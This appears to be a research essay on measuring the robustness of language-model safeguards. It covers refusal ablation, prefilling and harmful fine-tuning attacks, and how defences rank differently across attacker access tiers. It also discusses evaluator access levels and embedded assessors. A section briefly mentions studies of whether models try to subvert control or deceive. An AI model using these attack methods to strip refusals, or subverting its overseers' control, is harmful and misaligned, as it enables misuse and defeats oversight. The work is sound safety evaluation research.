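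A model that passes has resisted only the attacks that somebody ran. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) therefore defines a guarantee relative to a family of attacks. If the family contains one training recipe, the guarantee covers only that recipe. A broader guarantee has to hold for every attack in a larger family, including those with different optimisers and step sizes. Casper's safety case would need the broader kind, because a model that resists one recipe may still fail against another, and its resistance to the first would then be little evidence that it resists prompt-level attacks.

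### The filters outside the model

Tampering tests examine the model by itself, but customers of a closed product also face its filters. For a given attack,

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model complies) × P(filters miss it | model complies).

Suppose an attack makes each of two models comply 90% of the time. If one company's filters miss 1% of the harmful exchanges and the other's miss half, the attack succeeds 0.9% of the time on the first product and 45% on the second. A tampering test could give both models the same score because it doesn't measure the filters. Testers can't estimate the filters' miss rate by testing them separately on ordinary harmful text, since a prompt that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the filters.

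Casper's argument can still hold despite this objection when a model passes, meaning that even fine-tuning can't make it give harmful answers. The first factor is then close to zero, so the quality of the filters hardly matters. If the model fails, as nearly all do, the developer has to attack the complete product to find out how much the filters stop.

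## When the ranking of models or defences reverses

Anyone choosing between two models or two defences needs to know which is safer as well as how badly each can fail. A model's worst case against an attacker who has its weights is at least as bad as its worst case through chat. But the model with the milder worst case under weight access isn't always the harder one to break through chat, as two invented models show.

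| | Worst-case ASR through chat | Worst-case ASR with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5% | 90% |
| Model Y | 20% | 40% |

Both models stay within the ceiling. X is the better choice for a hosted product, and Y would do less damage if its weights became public.

The ceiling settles the order in only one situation. Let L be a model's worst-case success rate at the lower tier and H its rate at the higher one. If H(Y) < L(X), then

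L(Y) ≤ H(Y) < L(X) ≤ H(X),

and Y is safer at both tiers. Y would have to hold up better against someone with its weights than X does against someone typing messages. That is rare, because nearly every model fails badly once an attacker has the weights. Otherwise, only experiments can show whether the order carries over.

### SEAM and TAR change places

The clearest reversal is in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026). (This is not the Kuo team that imitated models' reasoning in *H-CoT*.) The paper tests TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Both defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav used prefilling and refusal ablation, which involve no training.

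Each defence was applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the same training data, and the resulting models were tested on three sets of harmful requests. HarmBench's judge model gave each answer a yes-or-no label. Each cell shows the attack success rate for SEAM, then for TAR.

| Attack | BeaverTails (SEAM / TAR) | AdvBench (SEAM / TAR) | HarmBench (SEAM / TAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 5% | 0% / 4% | 1% / 29% |
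| Prefix | 6% / 9% | 7% / 13% | 10% / 27% |
| Ablation | 73% / 26% | 96% / 62% | 93% / 33% |
| Ablation and prefix | 73% / 28% | 88% / 43% | 87% / 38% |

SEAM did better than TAR on all three sets, both with no attack and with a prefix, but much worse on all three after ablation. On AdvBench, ablation succeeded against SEAM 96% of the time, compared with 97% for the same Llama model with neither defence. A developer who had compared the two on plain requests would have released SEAM, which gave almost no protection against ablation.

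The paper reports inconsistent results for TAR. One table puts the full ablation search's success rate against TAR at 33% on HarmBench and 62% on AdvBench. A second table, on how many versions of the attack an attacker needs to try, puts it at 77% and 68%. The attack succeeds more often against SEAM in either case, so the reversal holds, but the gap on HarmBench could be 60 percentage points or 16. In a later experiment with a different judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails, ablation succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 83% against TAR. TAR consistently resists ablation better than SEAM on this Llama model, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

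The direction doesn't hold for every model, either. Kuo and colleagues repeated the BeaverTails test on models with 1 to 2 billion weights. On Gemma, TAR was slightly ahead of SEAM both before ablation (5% against 7%) and after it (76% against 80%), so the ranking didn't reverse. On Qwen, the ranking depended on which of two low-effort attacks the tester used. The defences tied at 1% on plain requests, but a prefix succeeded 34% of the time against SEAM and only 2% against TAR, while ablation succeeded 16% of the time against SEAM and 26% against TAR.

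Several attack success rates also fell when the attacker did more. Adding a prefix to the ablated models lowered success on AdvBench from 96% to 88% for SEAM and from 62% to 43% for TAR. An attacker who can do both can also leave the prefix out, so the 43% figure understates their best success rate against TAR, which is at least 62%.

The prefix helped a lot on other models. For example, on a Llama model with 3 billion weights defended by SEAM, it raised the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 41% to 80%. Kuo and colleagues used a single generic prefix throughout, and Struppek and colleagues found that generic agreement worked far less often than the best prefixes. The low figures for prefilling alone are therefore probably underestimates, and SEAM's lead in that row might disappear with a better prefix.

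### Eight unlearning methods, ranked twice

A similar check is possible for unlearning, using figures from Che and colleagues. For the best version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced by each of eight unlearning methods, they report accuracy on the biology test after the most successful prompt attack and after the most successful tampering attack. They don't calculate how well the two rankings agree. Rank 1 goes to the method whose model regained the least, and tied methods share the average of their ranks.

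| Unlearning method | Accuracy after best prompt attack | Rank | Accuracy after best tampering attack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 27% | 1 | 67% | 7 |
| RR | 28% | 2 | 66% | 6 |
| TAR | 29% | 3 | 36% | 1 |
| RepNoise | 30% | 4 | 65% | 5 |
| PB&J | 32% | 5 | 64% | 3.5 |
| RMU | 34% | 6 | 57% | 2 |
| ELM | 38% | 7 | 71% | 8 |
| RMU + LAT | 39% | 8 | 64% | 3.5 |

Tampering recovered more than prompting did for all eight methods, so it gave an upper bound in each case, but the methods ranked differently under the two attacks. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 16 swapped order after tampering, 11 kept their order and one tied. GradDiff went from first to seventh.

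A rank correlation puts this in one number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. If a and b are a method's two ranks, and ā and b̄ are their averages,

ρ = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²] = −6.5 / √(42 × 41.5) ≈ −0.16.

Che and colleagues note that two of the models, those produced by GradDiff and TAR, often struggled with basic fluency. Without them, the correlation over the remaining six is about −0.23.

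Neither figure is good evidence that the order tends to reverse. With eight methods, a rough 95% interval around −0.16 runs from about −0.8 to 0.6, which includes a fairly strong positive relationship. Dropping GradDiff but keeping TAR changes the sign, giving about 0.05. The first four methods in the prompt ranking are also within three percentage points of each other, so their order could easily be chance. Still, a developer who picked the method with the best prompt results in this table would have learned almost nothing about how it would rank after tampering.

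This is compatible with the earlier finding that the milder tampering attacks were better for ranking models, since the strongest attack on a model was usually fine-tuning on biology papers.

The ceiling fixes the order of only two of the 28 pairs. TAR's 36% after tampering is lower than the results for ELM and for RMU + LAT after prompts alone, so TAR would rank ahead of both at either tier if these were true worst cases. However, the TAR model wrote poorly, so its higher rank is only a weak reason to prefer it.

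### Models that lead in chat tests

Public leaderboards mostly test through chat. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, evaluated 121 models this way and published the results in August. Their score for jailbreak robustness averages three tests: PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, a set of known jailbreaks, and requests written in ciphers. On this score Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, got 98.8 out of 100. That put it third among the 20 models in the main ranking, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 98.5 and well ahead of GPT-5 mini on 90.2. (It came only 17th overall, because the overall score also covers matters such as privacy and fairness.)

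*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested the same model with two attacks that chat users can't carry out: a malicious system prompt combined with prefilling, and refusal ablation. The paper also covers two much smaller models, one made safer during pretraining and one with a self-destructive safeguard. It reports "substantial increases in harmful response rates" and describes the safeguards as brittle.

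Qwen3.5-9B's near-perfect chat score poorly predicted what happens when someone runs the model at home. That is weaker evidence than a reversal, which a study could show only by attacking Qwen3.5-9B alongside a model that ranked below it in chat and finding that the other model resisted the attacks better. Subtracting a harmful response rate from 98.8 would not give the size of the drop either, because Deniz and colleagues used their own mix of attacks, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and another study's judge may classify the same responses differently.

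Two other models appear in both *aiXamine* and the prefilling study by Struppek and colleagues. In *aiXamine*'s chat tests, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.9 for jailbreak robustness and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8. That 40-point lead disappeared under prefilling, where the full set of prefixes succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning left empty, and 99.4% of requests to DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is rough because the requests and judges differ, and GPT-OSS-120B judged its own answers in *aiXamine*. However, when Deniz and colleagues rescored all the *aiXamine* tests with Gemma 3 27B as the judge, the new scores had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals.

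Comparisons within the prefilling study are better evidence, because every model got the same requests and judges. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused plain requests most often. In five tries, it gave harmful answers to 7.8% of them, compared with 15.6% for GLM-4.7. With each model's best prefix strategy, the order reversed, and the rates rose to 91.6% for Kimi and 73.7% for GLM.

In a second pair of models, the larger one is safer in chat but less safe under prefilling, whichever judge is used. On plain requests, the attack success rate in five tries was 8.4% for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights (the 0528 version based on Qwen) and 0.6% for the much larger Qwen3-2507 235B Instruct. With the best prefix strategy, the rates were 53.1% for the small model and 87.7% for the large one. Those rates require both judges to agree. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, the prefilled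 rates are 80.4% and 87.7%, and with Qwen3Guard alone they are 87.7% and 100%. The gap under prefilling therefore ranges from 7 to 35 points, depending on how the responses are judged.

The models mostly kept their order in this study. Across the six models the paper features, the rank correlation between attack success on plain requests and attack success with the best general prefix strategy is about 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 was the least robust on both measures, and Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most robust or tied for most robust on both. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is some reason to think chat results are partly informative about robustness to prefilling.

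The effect of a developer's own chat and safety training on resistance to tampering is also hard to predict. Hossain and colleagues found signs that it ran in opposite directions in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, though they describe this difference only as possible.

### Defences trained against one attack

Some reversals have little to do with the access tier. Kuo and colleagues built a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows TAR's general approach but simulates a different attack. During training, ART removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, measures how likely the copy is to write harmful answers, and adjusts the original to make those answers less likely. They compared the defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against ablation and against fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful.

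| Defence | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each defence did better than the other against the attack it simulates, TAR against fine-tuning and ART against ablation. Both attacks require the weights, so a difference in access can't explain why the ranking reverses. ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining the defences kept most of the benefit of each, but ablation still succeeded two times in three.

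On Gemma3-1B, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests in one test from 0% to 11%.

Rankings also reverse between chat attacks. In *aiXamine*, GPT-OSS-120B resisted PAIR better than GPT-5 mini did (88 vs. 75) but did worse on ciphers (88 vs. 97). Jailbreak robustness was the most uneven of the nine areas the paper tested. Within a single test, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points. So when a study uses only one attack at each access tier, a reversal between tiers may only reflect the change of attack.

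*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem with research on malicious fine-tuning. Researchers have largely tested defences against fixed attacks, but a real attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. A ranking based on a fixed attack may mostly reflect how closely each defence's training resembled the test. Adding a second fixed attack exposes the problem, as ablation did for SEAM, but doesn't solve it.

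### Protection that an attacker can remove

The ranking can also reverse when a model's safety depends on filters that only some attackers can avoid. Suppose a hosted model complies with 90% of attacks but its filters miss only 1% of the harmful answers, while a second model complies with 20% and has no filters. Through chat, attacks would succeed 0.9% of the time on the first model and 20% on the second. If both sets of weights became public, attackers could run the first model without its filters, and the rates would be 90% and 20%, which reverses the ranking even though neither model has changed.

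This makes leaderboards that mix hosted and locally run models hard to interpret. Deniz and colleagues left providers' filters switched on to test what customers encounter, and ran the open-weight models on their own machines. Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 98.5 therefore measures the model and whatever surrounds it, while Qwen3.5-9B's 98.8 measures the model alone. The scores fairly compare what a chat user would encounter, but they don't show which model has the better refusal training.

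An attacker can sometimes remove part of the protection even when it comes from the model itself. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking each gave harmful answers to 0.6% of plain chat requests. The best general prefix strategy succeeded on 90.5% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning left empty, compared with 32.4% for Qwen3-Next Thinking with its reasoning left on. But a prefix written specially for Qwen3-Next Thinking, with the reasoning cut short after it, reached 83.8%. The gap between the two models under prefilling therefore depends on how much work the attacker puts in.

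### How hard the tester searched

Refusal ablation can be done in many ways, because the attacker has to choose which layer to edit and how strongly. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 combinations on the 8-billion-weight Llama model and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. They also measured how well an attacker would do with fewer combinations, chosen either at random or for their success on a separate set of requests. Each cell again gives SEAM first and TAR second, using the table with the higher TAR figures.

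| Combinations tried | BeaverTails (SEAM / TAR) | AdvBench (SEAM / TAR) | HarmBench (SEAM / TAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at random | 4% / 5% | 4% / 13% | 5% / 30% |
| 5 at random | 16% / 12% | 16% / 35% | 22% / 52% |
| 20 at random | 39% / 19% | 49% / 52% | 56% / 66% |
| 5 selected in advance | 69% / 14% | 95% / 47% | 90% / 56% |
| All 96 | 73% / 26% | 96% / 68% | 93% / 77% |

With no attack or with one random combination, SEAM looks better than TAR on all three sets. On AdvBench and HarmBench, it still looks better after 20 random combinations. Only a tester who searched further, or selected combinations in advance, would have found that SEAM is the weaker defence. The attacker has the same access in every row, so the reversal depends on effort as much as on access.

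Selection mattered so much because a few edits worked on most of the requests to SEAM, and a random choice usually missed them. On HarmBench, a single combination, even when selected in advance, reached only 8% against SEAM and 40% against TAR. Five combinations reached 90% against SEAM and 56% against TAR.

The full search also gives the attacker many more tries than the plain requests did. Repetition may explain some of TAR's rise on HarmBench, since a single random edit left it at 30%, about the same as with no attack. Both defences faced the same 96 combinations, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing tiers.

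Fine-tuning attacks have the same problem. If a tester uses one recipe for all models, the ranking partly reflects which models the recipe happens to suit. Hossain and colleagues ran a separate search for each model and attack to reduce this effect.

### Lost ability that looks like safety

A model that has become bad at answering questions will also give fewer usable answers to harmful ones. TAR ranked first after tampering in Che and colleagues' results, but it scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original Llama model. Ranking it first for safety would be a mistake if nobody would want to use it.

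The TAR model that Kuo and colleagues trained was less damaged, but it had also lost considerable capability. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. Ablation then made it worse at following ordinary instructions. Its score for matching reference answers fell from 28.9 to 21.6, whereas SEAM's rose from 31.3 to 35.1. The judge assessed only whether an answer was harmful, so it may have counted some garbled answers as safe, which could explain part of TAR's lead after ablation.

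Damage probably isn't the whole explanation. With no attack, TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model, so it could still write text that the judge considered harmful. Kuo and colleagues attribute TAR's lead to a clearer internal separation between harmful and harmless requests. Their plots of the models' activations fit that account but don't rule out damage as a contributing cause. A judge that scored how useful each answer was would help to separate the two explanations.

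Refusing too much can similarly raise a model's place in a chat ranking. Qwen3.5-9B correctly handled only 41% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, which asks questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 81% with almost the same jailbreak score. Across all the models in *aiXamine*, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests (correlation −0.39). A broad habit of refusing helps against many kinds of chat attack, including ones the developer never thought of. But if much of that habit depends on one internal direction, as it did in the undefended models that Kuo and colleagues ablated, an attacker who has the weights can remove most of it in one edit.

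## What a published robustness claim covers

The claim that a model resisted attack can be true or false for the same weights, depending on what the attacker could do. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, the claim was fair for GPT-OSS-120B when it faced plain requests, but clearly wrong when the testers left its reasoning empty and prefilled its answer.

OpenAI's own safety testing found that this model stayed below the company's "High" risk level. That finding describes what the model could do after OpenAI had trained its refusals away, so it isn't evidence that the refusals resist attack.

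Written out in full, a robustness claim looks something like this:

Attackers with access A to system S, using attacks T with K tries at each request, got harmful answers to a share r of the requests, according to judge J.

A headline usually gives only the safeguard and the result. To work out which attackers the claim covers, a reader needs to know what access the test gave attackers and compare it with the access real attackers have.

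### Tested access and real access

| Published result | Access in the test | Access the public has | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: the UK AI Security Institute found a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours | Prompts | Prompts, to a version with updated safeguards | Customers could have broken the tested version; the current one may be harder or easier to break |
| Claude Fable 5: FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts | Prompts, including earlier turns and the system prompt | The same through an API, less in a chat app | Some evidence about customers, none about anyone who steals the weights |
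| Qwen3.5-9B: 98.8 out of 100 for jailbreak robustness in *aiXamine* | Prompts | Full weights | Covers people who only send prompts, such as a hosting company's customers |
| gpt-oss-120b: below "High" after OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning | Full weights | Full weights | The access matches, but a better-equipped attacker might get further |

Qwen3.5-9B has a near-perfect score but the largest gap between the access in the test and the access the public has.

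Che and colleagues point out the same mismatch in Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose weights Meta published after red-teaming that reportedly included no tampering attacks. Meta had therefore tested what people could get by prompting the models, but publishing the weights also let anyone retrain them. Outsiders soon did so cheaply, and *Badllama 3* reports stripping the safety training from Llama 3 8B in as little as one minute. Prompt-based red-teaming was still worth doing, since many people use Llama through a hosting company or inside another firm's product. But red-teamers with access to the weights could also have tried fine-tuning before the release.

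Outsiders have since tested some newer open-weight models at the access tier that attackers have. In 2026, Shi, Chen and Shen edited Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and found that it lost most of its refusals. Anyone deciding whether to build a hosted product on the model can start from its refusal rate as released, but assessing what its release made possible requires the rate after editing and some measure of how capable the edited model is.

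### Proposals for evaluators' access

Outsiders can run that kind of test on an open-weight model because they have its weights, but for a closed model they depend on the developer for access. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that prompts and replies alone are not enough. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarise the reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions bias which ones they choose. Without knowing a model's design, they may also misjudge why an input led to a particular output.

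The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, visible reasoning, versions from different points in training, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | System prompt, list of safeguards, how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
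| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' verdicts | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports, filter thresholds, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

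They read AL1 as the minimum under the EU code and consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3's model access on a closed model. Practice also fell short on time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is long enough to find obvious weaknesses but usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

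Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they fit safeguard testing imperfectly. An evaluator with AL3 access who always switches the filters off will learn a lot about the model but very little about how well the product resists misuse. None of the three lists includes prefilling, although AL3 would presumably allow it. So if a safeguard report gives only the level, readers can't be sure which attacks the evaluator could have tried.

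The labels have also started to mean different things in different papers. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but move some items between them. Raw reasoning and system prompts belong to AL1 in the original scheme and to AL2 in theirs. Two evaluators could both truthfully report "AL1 access" when only one of them had seen the model's reasoning. The term "black-box" already had this problem, and listing the permissions solves it in both cases.

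The AI Evaluator Forum, a standards group whose recommendation Charnock and colleagues cite, proposes a simpler rule, that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. Applying this rule to every feature would have revealed the Llama mismatch, because users of an open-weight model can do anything to it. The rule sets only a minimum, since testing with more access than users have may still reveal knowledge that prompts missed, as it did in the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues.

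Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. In a safeguard test, that might include which filters were running. At the highest level, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A test can therefore combine deep access with low assurance. For example, an evaluator might fine-tune a model through a special interface but have to take the company's word that it is the version customers will get.

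### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft of the model and the trade secrets behind it. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation of closed models, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Their project had Google's support and drew on 39 experts.

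Charnock and colleagues add some risks specific to safeguard testing. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model and probe its filters will learn which attacks work, and that knowledge would help real attackers if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, often just before a release.

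Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries where auditors see secrets. The developer can run the evaluator's fine-tuning or activation measurements on its own servers, so the weights never leave. It can restrict sensitive documents to a room on site, log what evaluators do, give them accounts that expire, and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably handle the risks of AL2.

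That seems right for theft of the weights, which an interface can prevent fairly well. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, because an evaluator can remember a working one after the account expires. But outside testers with only chat access already find and report jailbreaks, so developers have some practice managing that risk.

Protecting trade secrets is a reason to keep outsiders from fine-tuning a closed model to test its safeguards, but hardly a reason to withhold the results of such a test. The developer could run the test itself and publish how many training steps it took to remove the refusals, and what the model could do afterwards, without releasing any weights or training examples. OpenAI published that sort of result for gpt-oss.

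### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading closed developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Anthropic argues that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their conclusions.

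METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR used its right to disclose that these redactions had been made.

Employee-like access might well be enough to fine-tune Claude and test what remains of its refusals. But the November assessment covered a different subject, so outsiders learned nothing new from it about Claude's misuse safeguards at that access tier.

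On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI describing the initial focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use." Here, "safeguards" mainly means measures against a model that works against its developer. A customer asking for help with a weapon is a separate problem with separate defences.

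| Assessor | Announced work | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | Checkpoints, training and test outputs, monitoring records |
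| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, internal tests, transcripts |

None of these projects tests misuse safeguards by fine-tuning or editing weights. Goodfire's project comes closest to that level of access because its researchers will analyse the internals of a closed model. No outside evaluator had piloted this kind of analysis as of January. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings.

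Several people involved consider the access too narrow even for its stated purpose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that another researcher, Sydney Von Arx, objected that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

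The disclosure terms are better because Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Safeguard testers could use the same terms. Readers who know that a developer declined a request to fine-tune the model won't assume that a good result in chat also applies to fine-tuning.

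Testers of misuse safeguards may not need to be embedded in the developer's company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to testing only the final version of a model, because some dangerous behaviour arises earlier, while the company is using the model internally. For misuse by customers, the main thing to test is the final version with its filters running, which testers can reach from anywhere. They can't fine-tune it, edit it, or see which layer of safeguards stopped an attack, but a developer could let them do all of this through a restricted interface.

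### When a claim expires

Even a well-run test measures a system at one moment. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the conditions under which each finding holds, and having the finding lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met.

A change in attacker access affects claims of resistance and claims of vulnerability differently. If a provider adds a feature and changes nothing else, attacks that worked before will still work, but a claim that the system resists attack no longer covers everything an attacker can do and needs a new test. If the provider only removes a feature, earlier evidence of resistance still holds, but a successful attack that relied on that feature is no longer evidence that the system is vulnerable.

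Because Anthropic withdrew prefilling from its newest models, the 2024 prefix attacks are no longer relevant to them, but they are still relevant to Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepts prefixes. Once OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning, attacks through its own service will no longer be relevant either, though another company may keep offering to fine-tune the same model. Changes to the filters are less predictable. An update can block one attack and let another through, so it can overturn either kind of claim.

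Publishing a model's weights is the largest change of access a developer can make. The filters and account monitoring behind every earlier claim about the hosted product don't apply to downloaded copies, and anyone with the weights can edit the refusal training that remains. The developer can't reverse the release, whereas it can switch off an API feature and return to a configuration it has already tested.

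If someone steals a model's weights, a published claim about the robustness of its filters stays true for ordinary customers, who still face those filters. The claim no longer applies to the thief, or to anyone who downloads the weights if the thief shares them.

The developer's computer security therefore partly determines how long a closed model's chat results remain a good guide to its total risk. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND for how well a developer protects its weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, covers the same story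 but puts both companies below level 3, in which case even the protection against criminals is in doubt. On either account, "no universal jailbreak found" describes the risk from customers and is weak evidence about the risk from a hostile state.

### What a report needs to state

The following invented claim contains enough for a reader to interpret it:

In November 2026, testers attacked the model through its public API, with all filters and account monitoring on. The API offered no prefilling, log-probabilities or fine-tuning. The testers ran 40 attacks, with ten tries each, on 200 requests about cyber misuse. A judge model flagged answers to 20 of the requests, and human reviewers confirmed harmful answers to 6 of them, for an attack success rate of 3%. On harmless security questions, the successful attacks lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 74%.

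Leaving out any of these facts can change the meaning a great deal, as some actual results show.

| Fact | Test | Result under one condition | Result under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access tier | Claude 3 Haiku, same template, one try | 0% without a prefix | 96% with a prefix |
| Safeguards switched on | Many-shot attack with 205 examples | 61% without added warnings | 2% with warnings around the prompt |
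| Attempts | Plain requests to Llama 2-7B | No successes with one answer each | About half with 100 answers each |
| Judge | Requests translated into rare languages | 96.0% by searching for refusal phrases | 2.7% with a stricter model judge |
| Retained ability | Harmful fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro score of at least 53% with a cap on lost ability | 18% without the cap |

The report should describe the access tier as a list of permissions, noting any that the testers had but did not use. "Full access to the weights" means little if they only sent prompts. The report should also name each safeguard layer that was running, give the date, and say if the testers' accounts were exempt from monitoring.

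The number of attempts has to include every attack and every retry. The more attempts there are, the more accurate the judge must be. With 400 answers per request, as in the invented test, a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in a thousand, independently each time, would flag about 33% of requests even if the model always refused.

A claim that no attacks succeeded should include the number of requests tested. If 200 requests are a random sample from a larger set and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%, because a rate that high would produce no successes about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05). The requests must also involve the kind of misuse the claim covers.

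To show how much ability a model retains after an attack, a report should measure it before and after, on a skill close to the one an attacker would want. If the developer has added a defence, the report should also give the model's score without it, since a model that has lost ability can look safe.
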